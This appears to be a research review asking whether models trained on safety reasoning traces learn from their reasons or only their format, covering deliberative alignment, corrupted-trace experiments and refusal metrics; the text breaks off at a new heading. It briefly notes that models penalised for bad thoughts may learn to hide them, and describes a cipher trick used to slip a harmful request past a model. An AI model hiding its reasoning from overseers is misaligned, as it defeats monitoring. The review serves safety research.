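# Does the content of safety reasoning traces matter, or only their format?

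## What is a safety reasoning trace, and how can its content be separated from its format?

A safety reasoning trace is text in which a language model reasons about whether to answer a request before it responds. Since late 2024, several developers have trained models on such traces because they expect a model that has seen the reasons for a refusal to judge new requests better than one that has seen only the refusal. Whether models learn from those reasons is an open question. They might learn as much from the format, such as a pause before the answer, a mention of policy or a fixed closing phrase. Experiments in mathematics, planning and question answering raised this possibility, and researchers have tested parts of it on safety data. Nobody appears to have trained models on the full range of damaged safety traces and then tested them all against unfamiliar attacks.

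### Reasoning models and learning by imitation

A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. A reasoning model writes out its working before it answers, and this working is called the reasoning trace. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company's models learn to do this through reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward, and the working helps them follow the company's policies. Markers often separate the trace from the answer. For example, in *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2025), the model puts its thoughts between one pair of tags and its solution between another.

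A developer can also teach the habit by imitation. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer supplies prompts together with finished outputs and adjusts the model until it gives those outputs a higher probability. For a prompt x and an output made of the tokens t₁ to tₙ, training lowers the sum

L = − [ log p(t₁ | x) + log p(t₂ | x, t₁) + … + log p(tₙ | x, t₁, …, tₙ₋₁) ].

When this sum is unweighted, each token in the trace counts as much as each token in the answer. If a 300-token trace comes before a 10-token refusal, nearly all the terms belong to the trace. The sum doesn't measure whether the trace is true, and a false sentence that the model predicts well adds less to the loss than a true one that it predicts badly. Any advantage of correct reasoning must come indirectly, from making other text easier to predict, including the answer, which the model predicts conditioned on the trace.

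The example outputs often come from another model. Distillation here means running prompts through a strong model (the teacher) and fine-tuning another, usually weaker model (the student) on the responses. RLHF Book's *Lecture 7*, which accompanies a textbook on such training, also covers an older sense, in which the student learns to match the teacher's whole probability distribution and not just its text.

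### Why developers train on reasons

The simplest safety training pairs each harmful request with a stock refusal. These examples contain only a verdict, the decision to refuse or comply. A safety rationale is the text that explains the verdict.

OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) gives two reasons why verdicts alone are not enough. A model that must respond immediately cannot think through a borderline case, and a model that sees only labelled examples has to infer the standard behind them, which takes a lot of data and leaves the boundary in the wrong places. Researchers at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, describe the second problem in terms of generalisation, saying that demonstrations do not fully specify what the model should learn. *Refuse without Refusal* (Kim and Kim, 2026) includes a pair of questions that illustrates this problem, one about how to shoot someone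 and one about where to shoot a good photo. A model that has seen only refusals of the first kind could have learned to avoid helping with violence or to avoid the word "shoot", since both lessons fit the data. A rationale that names the violence should favour the right lesson, provided that the model learns from the rationale's content.

Rationales do not always appear in a trace. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) trained models to give reasons for ethical choices. Hidden thinking was switched off, so the "reasoning" is the explanation that the user reads. Kim and Kim also work with explanations in the visible answer. Experiments on visible explanations give only indirect evidence about traces, because a visible explanation may come after the verdict, while a trace always comes before the final answer.

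### Deliberative alignment, step by step

Most open work on safety traces copies some part of OpenAI's procedure. OpenAI starts with a reasoning model trained to be helpful, without any safety data. It also has a collection of prompts sorted by safety category and, for each category, a written specification of what the model may and may not do.

The developers add the relevant specification to each prompt and have a reasoning model respond. In a later OpenAI paper, *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) add that the prompt also includes instructions to consult the rules, decide whether to comply, and answer accordingly. Because the prompt contains the rules, the model's trace tends to cite them.

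A judge model with access to the specification then scores the results, and the developers discard the poor ones. Wang, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *STAR-1*, built an open dataset the same way and published their criteria. Their judge scored each example out of ten for safety compliance, policy relevancy (the trace applies only the rules that bear on the request) and reasoning accuracy (the trace is logical and agrees with the answer). From about 41,000 examples, they kept the 2,368 with full marks on all three, then selected 1,000 of those for variety. This filter mostly checks content, so people who build such datasets already select for correct and relevant reasoning, on the assumption that it affects what the student learns.

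Next the developers remove the rules from the prompt, so each training example contains only the request, the trace and the answer. This is a form of context distillation, which *Recontextualization mitigates specification gaming* defines as adding instructions while generating data and removing them for training, so that the model internalises them. During fine-tuning, the student has to reproduce traces that cite rules missing from its prompt. It could do this by learning the rules or by learning how policy talk usually sounds, and the procedure alone does not show which it has done.

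The last stage is reinforcement learning. The model writes its own traces and answers, and a reward model with access to the policies scores the answers. BlueDot Impact's plain-language guide, *Deliberative alignment*, explains that the reward model is shown the prompt and the final answer but not the trace, because a model penalised for bad thoughts may learn to hide them. So only fine-tuning directly supervises the wording of the trace. Reinforcement learning changes that wording only insofar as doing so leads to higher-scoring answers.

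A sample trace that OpenAI published shows the intended result, and little of its reasoning would fit any other request. A user sends a request in a simple letter-substitution cipher and tells the model not to print the decoded text. The model decodes it and finds a question about how to take payments for a pornographic website without leaving a trail for the police. It then goes through the policy on wrongdoing, notes that the cipher looks like a trick, and refuses.

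Open versions differ from OpenAI's original in ways that affect what an experiment can show. In the original, the teacher and student can be the same model. Pathmanathan and Huang (2026), in *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, instead take traces from stronger reasoning models and train ordinary models on them, some with as few as half a billion parameters. These students learn the rules and how to write a trace at the same time, so a gain could come from either. Jin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning over Precedents Alongside Statutes*, built a set of 500 examples, each with a request, reasoning and a response. As a useful contrast, they also trained on the same requests with a one-line refusal and no reasoning.

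For GPT-5, Yuan and colleagues at OpenAI have since replaced the choice between complying and refusing with three options: a direct answer, a high-level answer that stays within safe limits, or a refusal that points to something useful. The reward is r = h × s, where h is helpfulness and s is safety, each scored from 0 to 1. A fully unsafe answer gets no reward, however helpful it is. A curt refusal with s = 1 and h = 0.2 gets a reward of 0.2, while a careful partial answer with s = 1 and h = 0.7 gets 0.7. Jin and colleagues keep the older two-way verdict, which is easier to score but further from current practice.

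### Two error rates

The attack success rate is the share of harmful test prompts that a model complies with. The over-refusal rate is the share of harmless test prompts that it refuses. Definitions vary slightly. *When LLM Defenses Backfire* (2026) counts partial refusals as well as full ones, and Jin and colleagues report the complement, a non-refusal rate.

Suppose a model refuses every prompt in a test with 200 harmful and 200 harmless prompts. Its attack success rate is 0%, a perfect score, because it complies with none of the harmful prompts. But it also refuses all the harmless ones, an over-refusal rate of 100%, so it is useless. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) concludes that a fall in attack success is meaningless unless the effect on harmless prompts is also known.

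The point extends to any model whose refusals don't depend on the request. If a model refuses at random with probability q, its expected attack success rate is 1 − q and its over-refusal rate is q, so the two add up to 1 for any q. Only a model that distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones can bring the sum below 1. This matters for studying rationales because fine-tuning on many refusals may simply raise q. A student trained on nonsense followed by "I must refuse" could then match one trained on sound reasons if the evaluation leaves out harmless prompts.

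The choice of harmless prompts matters too. *XSTest* (2023), the standard test, consists largely of safe prompts that a model might wrongly refuse. It compares testing with harmful prompts to checking a classifier for false negatives, and testing with safe prompts to checking it for false positives. Random small talk would be a much weaker check, since a model that refuses prompts because they contain alarming words would still pass.

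### What an experimenter can vary

The format of a safety reasoning trace consists of its delimiters, length, stock phrases and fixed sequence of parts. Its content is the claims it contains about the request and the rules, and whether those claims are true and relevant. Logical structure, which is the order of the steps and how one depends on another, falls between the two.

| Property | How to change it | Kind |
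|---|---|---|
| Presence | Delete the trace and keep the answer | Trace or no trace |
| Layout | Remove delimiters or stock phrases, or change the length | Format |
| Order | Put the steps in random order | Logical structure |
| Subject | Substitute reasoning that has nothing to do with safety | Content |
| Fit to the request | Use reasons that name no act, or reasons written for another request | Content |
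| Rule | Reason from a rule that does not apply | Content |
| Verdict | Keep the reasons and reverse the decision | Decision |

*RAPO* (2026) models each piece of a safety trace as a concept, such as making a bomb, paired with a judgement on that concept, such as "harmful". This helps to distinguish the lower rows, because an experimenter can replace either the concept or the judgement and leave the other unchanged.

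The rows are not independent, though. A trace about algebra cannot contain the right safety rule, and a trace borrowed from another request usually contains a different rule. If performance falls after such a swap, it is unclear which row's change caused the fall.

### One request, five rationales

Kim and Kim use the request "Research ways to make counterfeit money" to contrast explanations that name the act with explanations that do not. The main variants below all respond to this request, and each would come before the same short refusal.

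| Version | Rationale |
|---|---|
| Correct | The user wants instructions for making counterfeit money, which is a crime. The rule on illicit behaviour forbids helping with crimes, so I should refuse. |
| Shuffled (by word) | Crimes making so the is forbids counterfeit I user on a refuse helping which the money should behaviour for crime rule with wants illicit instructions. |
| Swapped | The user wants an email that tricks people into revealing their bank details. The rule on personal data forbids helping to steal private information, so I should refuse. |
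| Generic | The user wants help with something illegal that could hurt other people. The rules forbid helping with requests of this kind, so I should refuse. |
| Policy-irrelevant | The user wants instructions for making counterfeit money, which is a crime. The rule on harassment forbids demeaning people for their religion, so I should refuse. |

Shuffling the words of the correct version removes nearly all its meaning. Reversing the order of its two sentences would do far less harm, because a reader could still learn what the user wants, which rule applies and what follows. Reordering the lines of a long proof would do more harm, because later lines depend on earlier ones. Results on shuffled mathematics may therefore not apply well to short safety rationales.

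The swapped version is a fluent, sensible trace written for a different request. Some papers also call this "shuffled", because the experimenter shuffles whole traces among the training examples, so readers have to check which operation a study performed. The source of the swapped trace also matters. A trace from another fraud request might still cite the right rule, while one from a harmless request would end in a decision to help, contradicting the refusal that follows.

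The generic version is true but leaves out the act, so it tests the effect of specificity, not correctness. The policy-irrelevant version identifies the act correctly but applies a harassment rule that has no bearing on it. This version doesn't isolate the effect of the rule, because it still describes counterfeiting as a crime, and a student could learn to associate crime with refusal while ignoring the harassment rule. To test whether the rule matters, an experimenter would have to cut that clause from both the correct and the policy-irrelevant versions.

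All five traces reach the same verdict, and all but the shuffled one have the same layout. A student model that learned only to write two tidy sentences ending in "so I should refuse" could have learned that from any of the other four.

In this literature, "structure" can include more than format. Li and colleagues divide a trace into local content and global reasoning structure. Their "structure" includes reflection, backtracking and the logical coherence of the whole, and they disturb it by deleting, inserting or reordering steps. Many readers would count whether one step follows from another as content. Li and colleagues also count stock words such as "wait" as content, although these belong to format as defined above. A finding that structure matters, in their sense, would therefore not show that layout matters, since the effect could as easily come from the model's need for coherent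 reasoning.

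## Where does the claim that structure matters more than content come from?

The claim comes mainly from a February 2025 paper by Li and colleagues, subtitled "Structure, not content, is what matters!" They fine-tuned a model on mathematics traces they had corrupted in various ways. The model performed better when the traces contained false statements than when their steps were in the wrong order. None of the experiments behind the claim used safety data, so applying it to safety rationales is an inference from other tasks.

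The idea is older than reasoning models. *Rethinking Dense Sequential Chains* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2026) describes two studies from 2022 that put faulty worked examples into prompts. Min and colleagues found that wrong labels on the examples did little harm, and Madaan and Yazdanbakhsh found that the pattern of the reasoning mattered more than its facts. But a prompt doesn't change the model itself, so neither study could show what a model learns from faulty reasoning.

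### Damaging mathematics traces one way at a time

Li and colleagues started with Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an open model that does not normally write long traces. They collected 4,618 traces in which another model, QwQ-32B-Preview, had reached the right answer to a mathematics problem. They made altered copies of this dataset, each with one kind of change, and fine-tuned the Qwen model separately on each copy with the same settings. For the wrong-answer set, they instead used a similar number of different traces that ended in a wrong answer.

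To change the structure, the researchers first had a language model divide each trace into steps, mostly at points of backtracking or self-checking. They then shuffled the steps, deleted them, or replaced them with steps from other problems. These edits did not change the written-up solution that followed each trace. The table gives average accuracy over four sets of test problems: MATH500, AIME 2024, AMC 2023 and OlympiadBench.

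| Training data | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 56.7 |
| Correct traces | 66.3 |
| Traces with wrong answers | 63.1 |
| 70% of digits randomised | 62.0 |
| All digits randomised | 2.7 |
| All reasoning keywords removed, such as "wait" | 63.0 |
| All steps shuffled | 56.1 |
| All steps deleted | 49.5 |
| All steps replaced with steps from other problems | 44.5 |

The figure for the untrained model appears to be a mistake. Its four scores average 54.2, which is also the average Li and colleagues give elsewhere in the paper. The model trained on fully shuffled traces therefore did slightly better than the untrained model, not slightly worse.

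Some of the gaps are too small to interpret. AIME 2024 has 30 problems, so each is worth 3.3 points. Wrong-answer traces scored 3.2 points below correct ones on average, and most of that gap comes from three AIME problems. The keyword results are also noisy. The average score was 62.3 with 20% of the keyword sentences removed, 65.9 with half removed, and 63.0 with all removed, whereas a real effect should grow as more sentences are removed. The loss from shuffling every step is more convincing because it appears on all four tests and includes 7.4 points on MATH500, which has 500 problems.

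The amount of damage also matters. When Li and colleagues altered only a third of the steps, the averages were 62.3 for shuffling, 62.3 for deletion and 63.7 for insertion, about the same as for wrong answers or removed keywords. We have no common scale for comparing the severity of shuffling every step with that of randomising 70% of the digits, so we can't conclude from the table that structure matters more than content in general.

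### What the edits did to meaning

Li and colleagues treat inserted steps as damage to structure, but a trace made of steps from other problems has also lost its relevant content. A geometry problem might now come with a step about counting combinations. These traces still look like reasoning, and the model that learned from them still wrote long responses full of words such as "wait". Its accuracy nevertheless fell almost ten points below that of the untrained model. If format were enough, this training should have worked. (Whole traces swapped between problems, which at least stay coherent, did far less harm in a different task, as Valmeekam (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*, reports.)

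Shuffling keeps all the sentences in a trace but changes what many of them convey. A step that rules out "the other case" means little before the trace has introduced any cases. Over 92% of responses from the model trained on shuffled steps began with a word such as "Alternatively" or "Wait", before there was anything to reconsider. The model also referred back to calculations it had never made.

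The order of a trace could still matter, independently of its layout, even when reordering loses no meaning. A model writes from left to right and can do only limited computation per token, so it often needs to write out the working before it can state a result. *Information-Preserving Reformulation of Reasoning Traces for Antidistillation* (2025) proposes making traces hard to copy by moving each intermediate conclusion ahead of the working that supports it. A human can still follow the trace, perhaps more easily, but a student model that imitates it has to state conclusions it has not yet worked out.

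When every reasoning step was deleted, the model learned only from the written-up solutions, and its average response on MATH500 shrank from 3,551 tokens to 482. Li and colleagues acknowledge that shorter responses could account for part of the fall in accuracy.

Accuracy holds up when 70% of the digits are corrupted but collapses at 100%, and a simple calculation suggests why. If an experimenter replaces 70% of the digits with random ones, the right digit remains in 30% of places and turns up by chance in another 7%. It therefore appears 37% of the time, against 7% for each of the nine wrong digits, so a student model that learned these frequencies and wrote the most likely digit would still write the right one. When every digit is random, each of the ten appears 10% of the time, and the right digit is no more common than any other. This calculation ignores the corruption of the surrounding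 digits, but it shows how a model can tolerate many random errors and still depend on the content that remains. Li and colleagues also do not specify whether they randomised the digits in the final solutions. If they did, the model would have learned to give random answers, and that alone could explain the collapse.

### A wrong answer can follow mostly sound reasoning

One slip in arithmetic can spoil the answer to an otherwise sound solution, so the wrong-answer result doesn't show that models learn as well from bad reasoning as from good. In *Shape of Thought*, Chandra, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) checked small samples by hand: ten wrong-answer traces and ten right-answer traces from each of two models. Six of the ten wrong-answer traces from one model and seven of the ten from the other had only minor problems. Among the right-answer traces, four of ten and two of ten were fundamentally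 flawed. In one of these, the model counted the same course selections twice and reached the right total by luck.

They then tested reasoning that was bad throughout. They had a model write solutions with invented formulas and false lemmas, mixed these with right-answer traces in different proportions, and trained Gemma-2-2B, a small open model, on each mixture. The student solved 23% of the MATH500 problems when no traces were flawed, 18% when a quarter were, 14% when half were, 12% when three quarters were and 8% when all were. The untrained model solved 12% without any examples in its prompt, so training only on flawed traces was worse than no training. Training on ordinary wrong-answer traces gave 19%, close to the score with a quarter flawed.

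Correctness also mattered on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines three or four given numbers to reach a target. Three student models scored between 34% and 38% after training on traces with right answers, but 16% to 21% after training on traces with wrong ones. Chandra and colleagues point out that the puzzle demands a precise sequence of operations. They also cite Havrilla and Iyer, who found that models tolerate many isolated miscalculations but few errors that corrupt every later step.

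### Replications and contradictions

The wrong-answer result has held up well. In *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words*, Yu, Liang and colleagues (2026) had a small Qwen model attempt 3,000 mathematics problems 16 times each, which produced 22,222 traces with right answers and 25,778 with wrong ones. Across several Qwen and Llama models, training on only the wrong traces gave 97.7% of the accuracy of training on the right ones, and 94.7% of the improvement over the untrained model. The students did not simply memorise the wrong answers, since one of them, Qwen3-4B-Base, improved from about 13% to 34.6% on the problems for which it had seen only wrong answers, compared with 36.4% when trained on right ones.

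But sorting traces by their answers also changes which problems the student sees. *Hint Tuning* (2026) compares training on 1,000 traces with training on only the 421 that reached the right answer, and notes that the filter removed many long attempts at difficult problems. A student trained on wrong-answer traces may therefore benefit from harder problems while being harmed by worse reasoning. Yu and colleagues reduced this difference by drawing both sets from the same pool of problems, but they did not scramble or invent any reasoning, so their result extends only one row of Li and colleagues' table.

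Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Emperor's New Reasoning*, repeated more of the experiments in the table on a much smaller scale. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-7B on ten worked solutions at a time and averaged its accuracy over five mathematics tests.

| Ten training examples | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 37.8 |
| Correct solutions | 64.0 |
| Wrong answers | 62.6 |
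| Steps out of order | 52.4 |
| Garbled characters | 51.6 |
| Steps with a mismatched solution | 46.7 |
| Answers only | 8.3 |

Yang and colleagues conclude that the model mostly learned a format, because ten examples are too few to teach much mathematics. This could plausibly explain part of the gain, because even garbled text added about 14 points. But correct solutions added 26 points, so garbling the text lost nearly half the gain, and mismatching the solutions lost about two thirds. They use "format" to mean a step-by-step solution procedure, which is much more than layout.

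Shuffling also did less harm in this experiment than in Li and colleagues' work. Training on out-of-order steps still improved the model by 14.6 points over no training, compared with only about two points in Li and colleagues' study. The starting models probably explain some of the difference. Qwen2.5-Math-7B had not yet had instruction training, so almost any worked solution could show it how to respond, while Li and colleagues' model had already learned that.

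The importance of structure also varies between tasks. In *When Compression Helps and When It Hurts*, Lyu, Chen and colleagues (2026) shortened traces in several ways, from trimming words to rebuilding the whole argument from a template. In mathematics, accuracy fell steadily as the rewriting got heavier. On science and general-knowledge questions, heavy rewriting worked at least as well as light trimming. They argue that the results differ because science and general-knowledge questions accept many valid rationales, while mathematics depends on exact intermediate quantities. Safety questions seem closer to the first kind, which is another reason not to expect the shuffling result to carry over unchanged.

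Even in mathematics, light shuffling can have little effect on accuracy. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) shuffles a tenth of the tokens in part of each training trace for grade-school problems. The resulting model was nearly as accurate as one trained on clean traces, although none of the traces it wrote passed verification. The paper rejects the conclusion that reasoning does not matter, since a model may do useful work internally even when the text it writes is invalid.

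Chen and colleagues found almost the reverse of Li and colleagues' pattern when they gave models finished traces to read, without any training. On AIME 2025, shuffling the lines lowered accuracy by less than half a point, while masking the digits reduced it to zero. AIME answers are whole numbers, so the mask also hid the answer. Shuffling did lower one model's score on a programming test by almost ten points. But a model that only has to find an answer in a finished trace needs less order than one that has to produce the trace.

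### Question answering with deliberately wrong traces

In most of this work on mathematics, the reasoning is hard to check step by step. Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025), in *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes*, chose question-answering tasks in which simple rules could generate and verify each trace. The student receives a passage and a question, and its trace names the type of question and then quotes the fact needed to answer it. The incorrect traces contain a wrong type and a wrong fact but are paired with the right answer. For example, one question asks where a man worked while he was also employed at a certain university. The correct trace identifies the relation as "during" and quotes his job at a museum in those years. An incorrect trace might quote a job from the previous decade, but the final answer would still be the museum. This design is closer than the mathematics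 experiments to a safety test in which the refusal stays right and the reasons change.

The experiments used three datasets: CoTemp QA (questions about events that overlap in time), MARCO (real search queries) and bAbI (simple reading puzzles). The table gives the percentage of correct final answers. "No trace" means fine-tuning on questions and answers alone.

| Dataset | Model | Untrained | No trace | Correct trace | Incorrect trace |
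|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoTemp QA | Qwen3-1.7B | 6.4 | 60.3 | 52.9 | 63.9 |
| CoTemp QA | Llama-3.2-1B | 7.5 | 44.7 | 39.6 | 45.6 |
| CoTemp QA | Llama-3.1-8B | not given | 82.9 | 82.0 | 79.3 |
| MARCO | Qwen3-1.7B | 0 | 3.4 | 26.3 | 20.3 |
| MARCO | Llama-3.2-1B | 1.7 | 33.4 | 33.7 | 28.9 |
| bAbI | Qwen3-1.7B | 0 | 97.9 | 94.4 | 95.2 |
| bAbI | Llama-3.2-1B | 12.8 | 96.5 | 94.4 | 86.2 |

Correct traces gave the better result in four of the seven comparisons and incorrect traces in three, one of them by only three questions out of 376. Bhambri and colleagues conclude that a correct trace does not reliably lead to a correct answer, and the table supports this. It is weaker evidence that the content of a useful trace does not matter, because training with no trace beat training with correct traces in five of the seven rows. Where correct traces did not help, there was little benefit to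 lose by making them incorrect. The clear exception is Qwen3-1.7B on MARCO, where correct traces raised accuracy by 23 points over no trace. Incorrect traces produced about three quarters of that gain, so content mattered there, but less than the presence of a trace.

The models trained on incorrect traces also produced traces at test time that were less wrong than the ones they were trained on. On CoTemp QA, they still quoted the right fact in 57% to 75% of cases. Bhambri and colleagues also tested statistically whether correct traces and correct answers go together in these models. They found no significant link and take this to prove that the two are independent. But a non-significant result shows only that the test did not detect a link, and for one of the two models the statistic was 2.93, fairly close to the significance threshold of 3.84.

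In the same work, long traces from the reasoning model DeepSeek R1 led to the highest accuracy on CoTemp QA for every model but one. Human participants rated those traces the hardest to follow and the rule-generated ones the easiest. A trace can evidently help a student model for reasons that have little to do with how well it explains the answer to a person.

Nearly all these experiments judge training by the final answer, which can hide changes in the reasoning. *Better Accuracies, Worse Reasoning* (2026) audits the reasoning of a medical question-answering model before and after distillation. On the 784 questions the model answered correctly both times, the share of reasoning steps with errors rose from 22.1% to 37.5%. A safety evaluation that counts only refusals would miss a similar decline in the reasons given for them.

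### How far the claim reaches

Li and colleagues have since softened their wording. The version published in November 2025, *Language Models Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, drops the subtitle. According to its abstract, training on traces with incorrect content still improves a model significantly, while training on traces with damaged structure improves it less or makes it worse.

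That narrower claim fits the evidence. In tasks with checkable answers, a model can learn from traces that contain many local errors, provided that enough of the surrounding reasoning is sound and relevant. But content can still matter, since training on wholly flawed solutions, fully randomised digits or steps from other problems left models worse than no training. A short safety rationale also has less room for local errors than a mathematics trace of several thousand tokens. If a two-sentence rationale for refusing to help with counterfeiting cites the harassment rule, half of its reasoning is wrong. If the same mismatch recurs throughout the training data, the student may learn it as a rule, because it will not average out as random digits can.

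## Do traces taken from other problems still help on unfamiliar problems?

They can, but results from three experiments are mixed. In mazes, models trained on traces swapped in from other problems did at least as well as models trained on correct ones. In school mathematics, swapped traces were worse than no trace and useless on longer problems. In a task about comparing sentences, swapped explanations left models easier to mislead. None of these experiments used safety data. They also tested different kinds of unfamiliarity, since a problem can look different from the training examples, need more steps, or contain a cue that points to the wrong answer.

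### Mazes with another maze's search

Valmeekam and colleagues trained models to find a path through a maze on a 30 × 30 grid. Each cell is either open or a wall, and the model writes a list of moves from the start to the goal. The path counts as correct if every move is legal and the last one reaches the goal. The models had about 380 million parameters and started from random weights, with no earlier training on grids or anything else.

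The correct traces came from A*, a standard search algorithm. A* keeps a list of cells that it has reached but not yet explored. For each cell n it calculates

f(n) = g(n) + h(n),

where g is the number of moves from the start and h is the horizontal plus vertical distance to the goal, ignoring walls. If the start is at (1, 3) and the goal at (2, 5), the start has g = 0 and h = 1 + 2 = 3. The algorithm repeatedly takes the cell with the lowest f off the list and adds that cell's open neighbours, until it takes off the goal. The trace records every addition and removal, with the cell's coordinates and both costs.

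Each line of a trace is an operation, so a program can replay the trace and check it. The checker rejects a trace that enters a wall, jumps to a cell that isn't a neighbour, removes a cell that was never on the list, or ends with a different path from the one found by the search in the trace.

The researchers made the swapped version by giving each maze the trace of an unrelated maze and keeping the correct path. They did this for two training sets of 500,000 mazes each. One set contained Wilson mazes, which have corridors without loops, and the other contained Searchformer-style mazes, which have randomly placed walls and can contain loops. The tests covered both types, plus Kruskal and DFS mazes, which have no loops, and Drunkard's Walk mazes, which resemble caves. The table gives the percentage of correct paths on 1,000 mazes of each type.

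| Training mazes | Training traces | Wilson | Kruskal | DFS | Drunkard's Walk | Searchformer-style |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wilson | None (path only) | 10.0 | 6.9 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Wilson | Correct | 79.9 | 83.2 | 54.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Wilson | Swapped | 83.3 | 85.0 | 52.6 | 11.7 | 0.2 |
| Searchformer-style | Correct | 40.8 | 44.6 | 19.9 | 62.1 | 56.2 |
| Searchformer-style | Swapped | 45.8 | 51.0 | 29.0 | 95.4 | 89.1 |

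Although the models trained on swapped traces never wrote a valid trace, they slightly outperformed the correct-trace model on familiar Wilson mazes (83.3% against 79.9%) and far outperformed it on Drunkard's Walk mazes after Searchformer-style training (95.4% against 62.1%). The Drunkard's Walk gap persisted when the researchers repeated the Searchformer-style training from different starting weights (87.8% against 66.3%).

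The swapped-trace model's 33-point lead on the cave-like Drunkard's Walk mazes needn't reflect better generalisation to unfamiliar problems. It led by the same margin on Searchformer-style mazes, which were familiar to both models, so it had learned the task better overall.

Malformed output may also account for some of the gap. Across the five tests, 31% of the correct-trace model's traces contained a formatting error, compared with 4% of the swapped-trace model's. Valmeekam and colleagues also report that the correct-trace models often ran out of space before giving a path. A faithful trace must get longer as the search does, but a model trained on swapped traces can write a trace of any typical length and then answer.

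The researchers also swapped only some of the traces, using a smaller set of 50,000 Wilson mazes. Accuracy on Wilson mazes was 64.7% with a quarter of the traces swapped, 61.8% with half and 60.0% with three quarters. When all the traces were swapped, accuracy recovered to at least the level reached with correct traces. The researchers take this U shape as a sign that a model needs traces to be consistent, not meaningful. Another reading is that a model trained on correct traces can copy the path from the trace, while one trained on swapped traces has to find the path without it. A model trained on a mixture would then have to learn both methods from the same amount of data.

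Reinforcement learning on 10,000 further mazes improved all the models. On Wilson mazes, the Wilson-trained models rose to 89.6% with correct traces and 99.5% with swapped ones. On Drunkard's Walk mazes, the gap between the Searchformer-style models shrank from 33 points to 8 (91.2% against 99.2%). The traces did not improve, and the swapped-trace models still wrote no valid ones. Among the Searchformer-style mazes that the correct-trace model solved, the share with a valid trace fell from 81% to 43%.

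### The same swap in a pretrained model

Safety training starts from a model that has already learned from a large amount of text, so the most relevant maze result comes from a pretrained model. Valmeekam and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, which has about 20 times as many parameters, on 50,000 Wilson mazes, with the search written out in English sentences. They describe the result as preliminary.

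| Training | Wilson | Kruskal | DFS | Drunkard's Walk | Searchformer-style |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untuned model) | 1.3 | 1.5 | 1.3 | 14.5 | 0.2 |
| Path only | 99.7 | 98.5 | 78.2 | 61.5 | 0.2 |
| Correct traces | 100.0 | 99.9 | 99.3 | 53.4 | 6.0 |
| Swapped traces | 98.0 | 98.2 | 76.6 | 38.1 | 0.7 |

They conclude that their findings may extend to pretrained models, since swapped traces raised accuracy far above the untuned model's. But training on paths alone also did this, and it beat swapped traces on four of the five maze types and trailed by half a point on the other. On DFS mazes, correct traces added 21 points to the path-only score and swapped traces added nothing. On Drunkard's Walk mazes, every kind of trace lowered the score, and swapped traces lowered it most.

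A likely reason swapped traces helped the small models so much and this one not at all is that they still contain a lot of information about grids, such as which cells are neighbours and how costs change from one cell to the next. A model that starts from random weights could learn this from the traces, but would learn much less of it from a short list of moves. A pretrained model has already learned most of it. The experiments do not test this explanation, but if it is right, the small models' large gain came from general content, not format. As the researchers point out, Qwen3-8B's original training may also have included maze problems, which would leave less for any trace to add.

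### School mathematics that needs more steps

*Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, by Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues, applies the same swap to grade-school math word problems generated by a program called iGSM. In one problem, each manatee has 18 of one organ and 21 of another, each salt marsh has 21 manatees, and the question is how many organs a marsh contains. The trace works out one quantity per sentence. All arithmetic is modulo 23, so 18 + 21 gives 16 organs per manatee, and 21 × 16 gives the answer, 14 organs per marsh.

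The generator records which quantities depend on which, so a checker can confirm that each step uses the right inputs and gets the right result, and that the trace ends with the requested quantity. The models were small (124 million parameters) and started from random weights. They trained on problems with up to 15 operations and were then tested on problems with up to 23. A model that always answers 0 would score about 15%, because a zero anywhere in a chain of multiplications makes the result zero. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

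| Training traces | Up to 15 operations | Exactly 15 | 20 | 23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 100.0 | 98.8 | 83.3 | 58.0 |
| None (answer only) | 87.6 | 24.7 | 18.0 | 17.7 |
| Swapped | 81.7 | 19.9 | 16.5 | 17.4 |
| First 10% of sentences shuffled | 99.9 | 98.5 | 83.9 | 60.1 |
| First 30% shuffled | 98.6 | 74.9 | 43.5 | 27.8 |
| First 50% shuffled | 93.5 | 42.9 | 18.4 | 15.0 |
| All shuffled | 66.6 | 4.8 | 1.8 | 1.2 |

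Unlike in the maze result, the model with swapped traces did worse than the one with no trace, solving 82% of problems against 88%. Most of the familiar test problems were short, so these averages obscure how quickly accuracy with swapped traces fell as problems got longer. With up to four operations, both models solved nearly all the problems. At ten operations, the swapped-trace model solved 37% and the no-trace model 58%, while the correct-trace model still solved all of them. At 20 operations, accuracy was about the guessing level with swapped traces and 83% with correct ones. A mismatch in length doesn't explain the drop, since swapped traces with the right number of operations gave 16% at 20 operations.

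In the shuffled versions, Puduppully and colleagues scrambled only the words in the opening sentences of each trace. Because they rounded to whole sentences, they scrambled 21% of the tokens in the "10%" version and 29% in the "30%" version. That small increase cut accuracy at 20 operations from 84% to 44%.

A little shuffling was probably harmless for two reasons. The first sentence of a trace can only define a quantity that depends on no other, so the model may not need to see it written out. The shuffled block also keeps all the right names and numbers, which a swapped trace does not. The models trained on the most heavily shuffled traces usually didn't finish their answers to the longer problems, so they scored below the level of guessing.

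Puduppully and colleagues propose a plausible explanation for the disagreement with the maze results. Unfamiliar mazes have a different layout but stay on the same 30 × 30 grid, while harder iGSM problems need a longer chain of calculations. Valmeekam and colleagues tested a correct-trace model on mazes that required longer searches, and its accuracy fell from 68% to 16%, but they did not run that test with swapped traces. The form of the answer may also matter. A maze path is a list of steps, so a model can work it out while writing it, whereas an iGSM answer is a single number, so the model can only do its working in the trace.

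### Swapped explanations and misleading cues

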